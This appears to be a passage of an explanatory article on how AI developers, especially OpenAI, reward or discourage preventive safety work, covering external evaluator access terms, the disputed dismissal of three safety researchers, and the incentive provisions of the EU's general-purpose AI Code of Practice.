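*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which also limit what it can publish. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger welcomes the programme and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

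OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Some restrictions are understandable, because the company needs to protect trade secrets and private information about its staff. But the four assessments cover models and safeguards, not management, so even if they go very well, they may reveal little about whether OpenAI's engineers get credit for prevention.

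### The personal cost of raising concerns

A month before those agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job.

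Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and a company needs to enforce rules about confidential information. But other engineers have to guess what the dismissals mean for them. An engineer may hope that reporting an unsafe test environment will slightly improve her rating, but she may keep quiet if she sees even a small chance of losing her job and her unvested shares. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

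### Other developers and the European code

No comparable account of how reviews treat preventive safety work appears to be public for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-level access before OpenAI did, but that doesn't show how it rates an engineer who spends a quarter on hardening.

Some of these companies have, however, made a promise about incentives by signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, companies agree to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the chapter lists signs that they are doing so. One sign is that the staff who assess and reduce serious risks have incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and enough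 independence to judge the risks without bias. Other signs are that staff can challenge decisions, that anonymous surveys find them comfortable raising concerns, and that the company doesn't retaliate against those who do.

AESOP Academy (2026), an educational site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories, though xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral have also signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

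The provision on incentives is much vaguer than the rules on bankers' bonuses. A developer could meet it by paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares, or perhaps just by telling them that their bonuses don't depend on a release. It also covers people who work on serious risks, so it may not apply to an engineer who mainly works on a calendar feature, even if she is the one who knows where the test environment is weak.

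OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the EU code and a Californian law on AI transparency. Documents like this let regulators compare a company's promises with what it does. For incentives, the most useful comparison would be with the company's performance ratings. A regulator could ask for anonymized reviews of engineers who delayed a release on safety grounds and see whether they were rated lower than colleagues who shipped on time.
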